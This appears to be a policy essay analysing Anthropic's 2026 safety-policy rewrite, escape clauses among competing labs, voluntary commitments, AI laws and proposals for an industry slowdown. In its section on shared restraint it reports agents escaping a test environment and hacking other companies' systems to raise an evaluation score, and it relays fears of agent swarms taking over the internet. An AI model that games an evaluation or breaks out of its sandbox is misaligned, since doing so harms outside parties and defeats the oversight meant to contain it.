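The February 2026 rewrite set no date for restoring the duty to pause. Anthropic must explain in a Risk Report every three to six months why it is going ahead, which gives it a regular occasion to reconsider, but a weak explanation does not restore the duty. Williams and Freund point out that the rewrite also changed the default. Under the old policy, strong safeguards stayed in place unless Anthropic lowered them, which it could do if rivals had nothing similar. Now weaker safeguards stay in place unless Anthropic strengthens them, which it does only if other companies do the same or if it has a clear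 lead.

Anthropic does better at avoiding irreversible steps. It kept its existing protections, and it can still withdraw a model because it does not publish its models' weights, though it cannot undo the research those models have already sped up.

Exceptions without an end date can long outlast the reasons for them. Bavaria kept making routine inquiries under the Radicals Decree for 12 years after the federal government stopped. Among competing companies, another danger is that rivals will adopt the exception too.

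### How an exception becomes the norm

Suppose developers A, B and C each test a new model for 12 weeks before release. Each has promised only to test for at least as long as whichever of its two rivals tested less last time. Competition is tight, so none of them does more than it promised. Before the second release, C runs short of time and grants itself a one-time exception to test for only 8 weeks.

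| Release | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 2 | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 3 | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 4 and later | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |

At the third release, A and B cite C's exception and test for 8 weeks, while C goes back to 12, as it said it would. At the fourth release, C cuts its testing to 8 weeks to match A and B, which had cut theirs to match C. The norm has fallen by a third, even though C ended its exception on time and all three companies kept the promise to match.

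The fall is also hard to reverse. If A tests for 12 weeks once, B and C don't follow, because each matches only its less careful rival, and A soon returns to 8. But if B makes an exception and tests for 5 weeks, all three end up at 5. If each developer instead promises to match its more careful rival, C's exception lasts only one release, and a single longer test leads all three to test for longer.

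Anthropic's current policy contains promises of both types. It will match its competitors' overall protection only if all those with highly capable models can make strong safety arguments, so one careless company is enough to release Anthropic from that promise. Its clause on individual safety measures is based on the best competitor instead, and Williams and Freund hope other companies will copy it. However, the clause covers only measures that Anthropic can adopt at comparable or lower cost. Cheap safeguards can therefore spread, while expensive ones depend on the least careful company. OpenAI's 2025 clause usefully limited how far its safeguards could fall by requiring them to stay stronger than the rival's. Under that rule, A and B would have had to stop somewhere above 8 weeks.

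Real companies are less mechanical than this. One may test for longer than it promised because its staff or customers demand it. The example shows only how little the promises guarantee by themselves.

### Whether other companies followed

Anthropic added its broad escape clause in October 2024, Google DeepMind published its passage on collective adoption in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with its clause on marginal risk that April. This sequence is consistent with copying, but the three companies may have reached similar wording independently, because METR had recommended some flexibility to all developers in 2023.

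Williams and Freund feared that the February 2026 rewrite would start a second round of loosening, because many companies had modeled their policies on Anthropic's. There is little evidence that it did. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, published a week later, described a general loosening, but its main examples were Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. Neither shows another company weakening its safety framework because Anthropic had.

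Ratings from before the rewrite indicate that a leading company's safety practices would get much worse if they sank to the level of the least careful companies. The Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade companies on their safety practices. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies received a D or D-minus. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each improved slightly since July. The leading companies had little room to fall in planning for the most extreme danger, losing control of much more powerful systems, because no company scored above a D there.

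It is also unclear how far competitors have copied the parts of the new policy that Anthropic is proud of. Shortly after the rewrite, Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier company gave structured explanations of its decisions to proceed, like those in Anthropic's Risk Reports. They noted that California and the European Union expect broadly similar information, so other developers may be writing something comparable for regulators without publishing it.

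Embedded evaluators spread much faster. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei committed Anthropic to them on September 12, 2026, and that OpenAI made the same commitment within four days. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also liked the idea. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House then recommended similar steps for the whole industry, and that its task force on superintelligence has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

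This is a success for the race to the top, though companies can adopt the measure without stopping any work. It also came after a summer of alarming incidents, when every developer had reason to look careful, so nobody can tell from 2026 whether Anthropic's rewrite would have spread in a quieter year.

### How well companies keep voluntary promises

Matching a rival's promise achieves little if the rival does not keep it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, uses a detailed rubric to grade 16 companies on the eight commitments they made, beginning in July 2023, based on what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

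The researchers could grade only public evidence, so a company that scored zero may have had security measures it did not disclose. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, but outsiders, including rivals who promised to match those measures, cannot tell whether they exist.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and four more joined later. By Williams and Freund's count, only 12 companies had a framework in early 2026, so at least eight of the 20 had not kept that promise. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they chose themselves. They made no exception for careless rivals, and Anthropic's current policy is hard to reconcile with that commitment.

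Some pledges have an end date. In 2024, leading AI companies promised to limit the harm their products might do to elections. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that the pledge expired at the end of that year and that the conference where the companies had announced it made no effort to replace it in 2025. Although an end date is a safeguard when it applies to an exception, companies can let a restraint with an end date lapse without anyone having to defend the decision.

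Older industries offer longer records. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, American chemical companies founded a safety program called Responsible Care. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, compared members' plants with similar plants outside the program between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% relative to the comparison plants. The program did not require outside certification during those years. Chemical plants are not AI laboratories, but the result is a reason not to assume that a joint promise improves behavior when nobody checks it.

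### What the law adds

In the example of the three developers, a legal minimum of 10 weeks of testing would prevent C, and anyone who copied its exception, from going below 10. If only A set itself that minimum, A would stop at 10, but B and C would take turns dropping to 8.

The laws now in place mostly regulate how a company writes and follows its own framework.

| Law or code | What the framework must cover | Whether the company can rewrite it |
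|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | How the company sets danger thresholds, reduces catastrophic risk, protects unreleased weights and manages risk from internal use | Yes, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same | Yes, on similar terms |
| EU code of practice | How the company will assess and reduce systemic risks, and how it decides which risks are acceptable | Yes, but it must send the new version to the EU's AI Office, and that version must still meet the code |

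SB 53's framework rules apply to developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislators dropped this ban in their final agreement.

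Neither state's law would have stopped the February rewrite. SB 53 was already in force, and Anthropic published its reasons on the same day as its new policy. Anthropic also meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, so California could never have enforced the promise to pause. This points to a weakness in such laws. If a state can punish a company for breaking its published rules, the company has a reason to publish modest ones and keep its ambitions in another document.

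These laws do prevent a company from publishing one standard and quietly following another. But disclosure could also speed up the copying. In the example, C would have to announce and explain its exception, which would give A and B the evidence they needed to invoke their own clauses.

The EU code goes further. A company that signs it agrees to proceed with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, and otherwise to take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model. The company still writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, but it must defend them to a regulator. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. But the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks comes from the AI Act itself, so a company that leaves the code must satisfy the regulator in some other way. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine such companies up to 3%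 of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Tegmark thinks the developers could have had stronger laws years ago. He told Axios in March that the companies had stalled regulation and that "it's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place." He argued that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. He is too sweeping about Anthropic, which supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois. But those transparency laws left the pause commitment as easy to remove as before.

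### The turn toward shared restraint

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and Modal Labs while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said society might need time to adapt to such capabilities. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

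Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for going further. AI had begun to speed up its own development dramatically, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective". Amodei worried that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

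1. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, so that outsiders could verify what it promised.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of coordination are legally difficult for competitors, so governments would have to support this.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify compliance.

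Anthropic committed only to the first. That fits its February argument that a company should not accept the most burdensome restraints alone, but this time the proposal included a way for others to join.

Several rivals responded favorably to Amodei's essay. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, wrote that "Dario is right" and had earlier suggested that competitors spend a week or two testing each other's models. Rivals would have the skill and motive to find faults, but they would also gain from delaying one another. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and had already proposed a standards body that the industry would probably have to fund. Altman supported slower progress but not a stop, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." Days before the essay, OpenAI had said it would support international rules for deciding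 when to slow or stop development.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that every company already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said market forces were enough. The US Treasury objected that "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

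Meta's refusal shows why agreement among most developers is not enough. If the others promise only to match what their rivals do, one company that stays out can set the pace for all of them. Amodei warns in his November essay that a single defector could endanger the public even if Anthropic and most of its rivals operated safely.

### Five principles and three bills

That essay sets out five principles for federal law, which Stanton (2026) summarizes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

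1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, and also internal training or use, through a defined process that guards against arbitrary decisions.
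3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** For instance, companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei wants these to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also opposes letting companies escape liability merely because they complied with the law, and Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points.

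Members of Congress have drafted three bills that overlap with this list. Hashim and his co-authors explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. They differ in how firm a minimum they would set:

- **The FRONTIER Act** would set no binding federal safety standards, so it would do least to stop a slide.
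- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and hold models to safety standards set by the government. Regulators could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of its research.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Anthropic changed its policy five times in roughly the 18 months before December 2026, so voluntary rules could change a lot before most of the Act's measures take effect.

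Passing any of these bills will be hard. As of September, 11 AI bills had cleared House committees, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will control both chambers from January. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects them to try to regulate AI and President Trump to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

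### Why restraint came back

Anthropic's defenders could say that this vindicates the February rewrite. The company stopped promising to hold back alone, said publicly which restraints everyone should share, and is now asking Congress to impose some of them. It has also resumed some restraint on its own by delaying its next model and waiting 14 days before using a new one for research.

But Anthropic has not restored the duty to pause, and the loosening has no end date. Amodei describes the company's recent actions as first steps "which we hope to formalize over time", so for now they rest on his decisions. The delay is due to end in January unless Anthropic extends it, and Constantin reports that Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment.

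Critics can point to considerable outside pressure. On September 16, a coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) told senators that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to." In October, safety advocates widely criticized Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which Hashim judged much weaker than the FRONTIER Act as it then stood. In November, voters gave control of Congress to a party that had promised to regulate AI. Amodei published his stronger proposals at the end of that month.

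Pressure does not fully explain Amodei's change of position, which began before most of the pressure arrived. In June, he wrote in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws were no longer enough and compared frontier models to airplanes, which regulators can ground. He wanted the government to be able to block releases then, but he did not ask for limits on the pace of progress and warned against getting "ahead of ourselves". He says he later went further because AI sped up and the Hugging Face incident showed what badly aligned agents might do.

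That explanation fits the dates best, since OpenAI's leaders also began to talk about pacing after the incident and before Amodei's essay. But it does little to defend the rewrite, because nothing in the February policy would have brought restraint back by itself. The developers changed their minds partly because one company's agents attacked another company. A harmful incident in a quieter political year, or one that a developer kept secret, might not have had the same effect.
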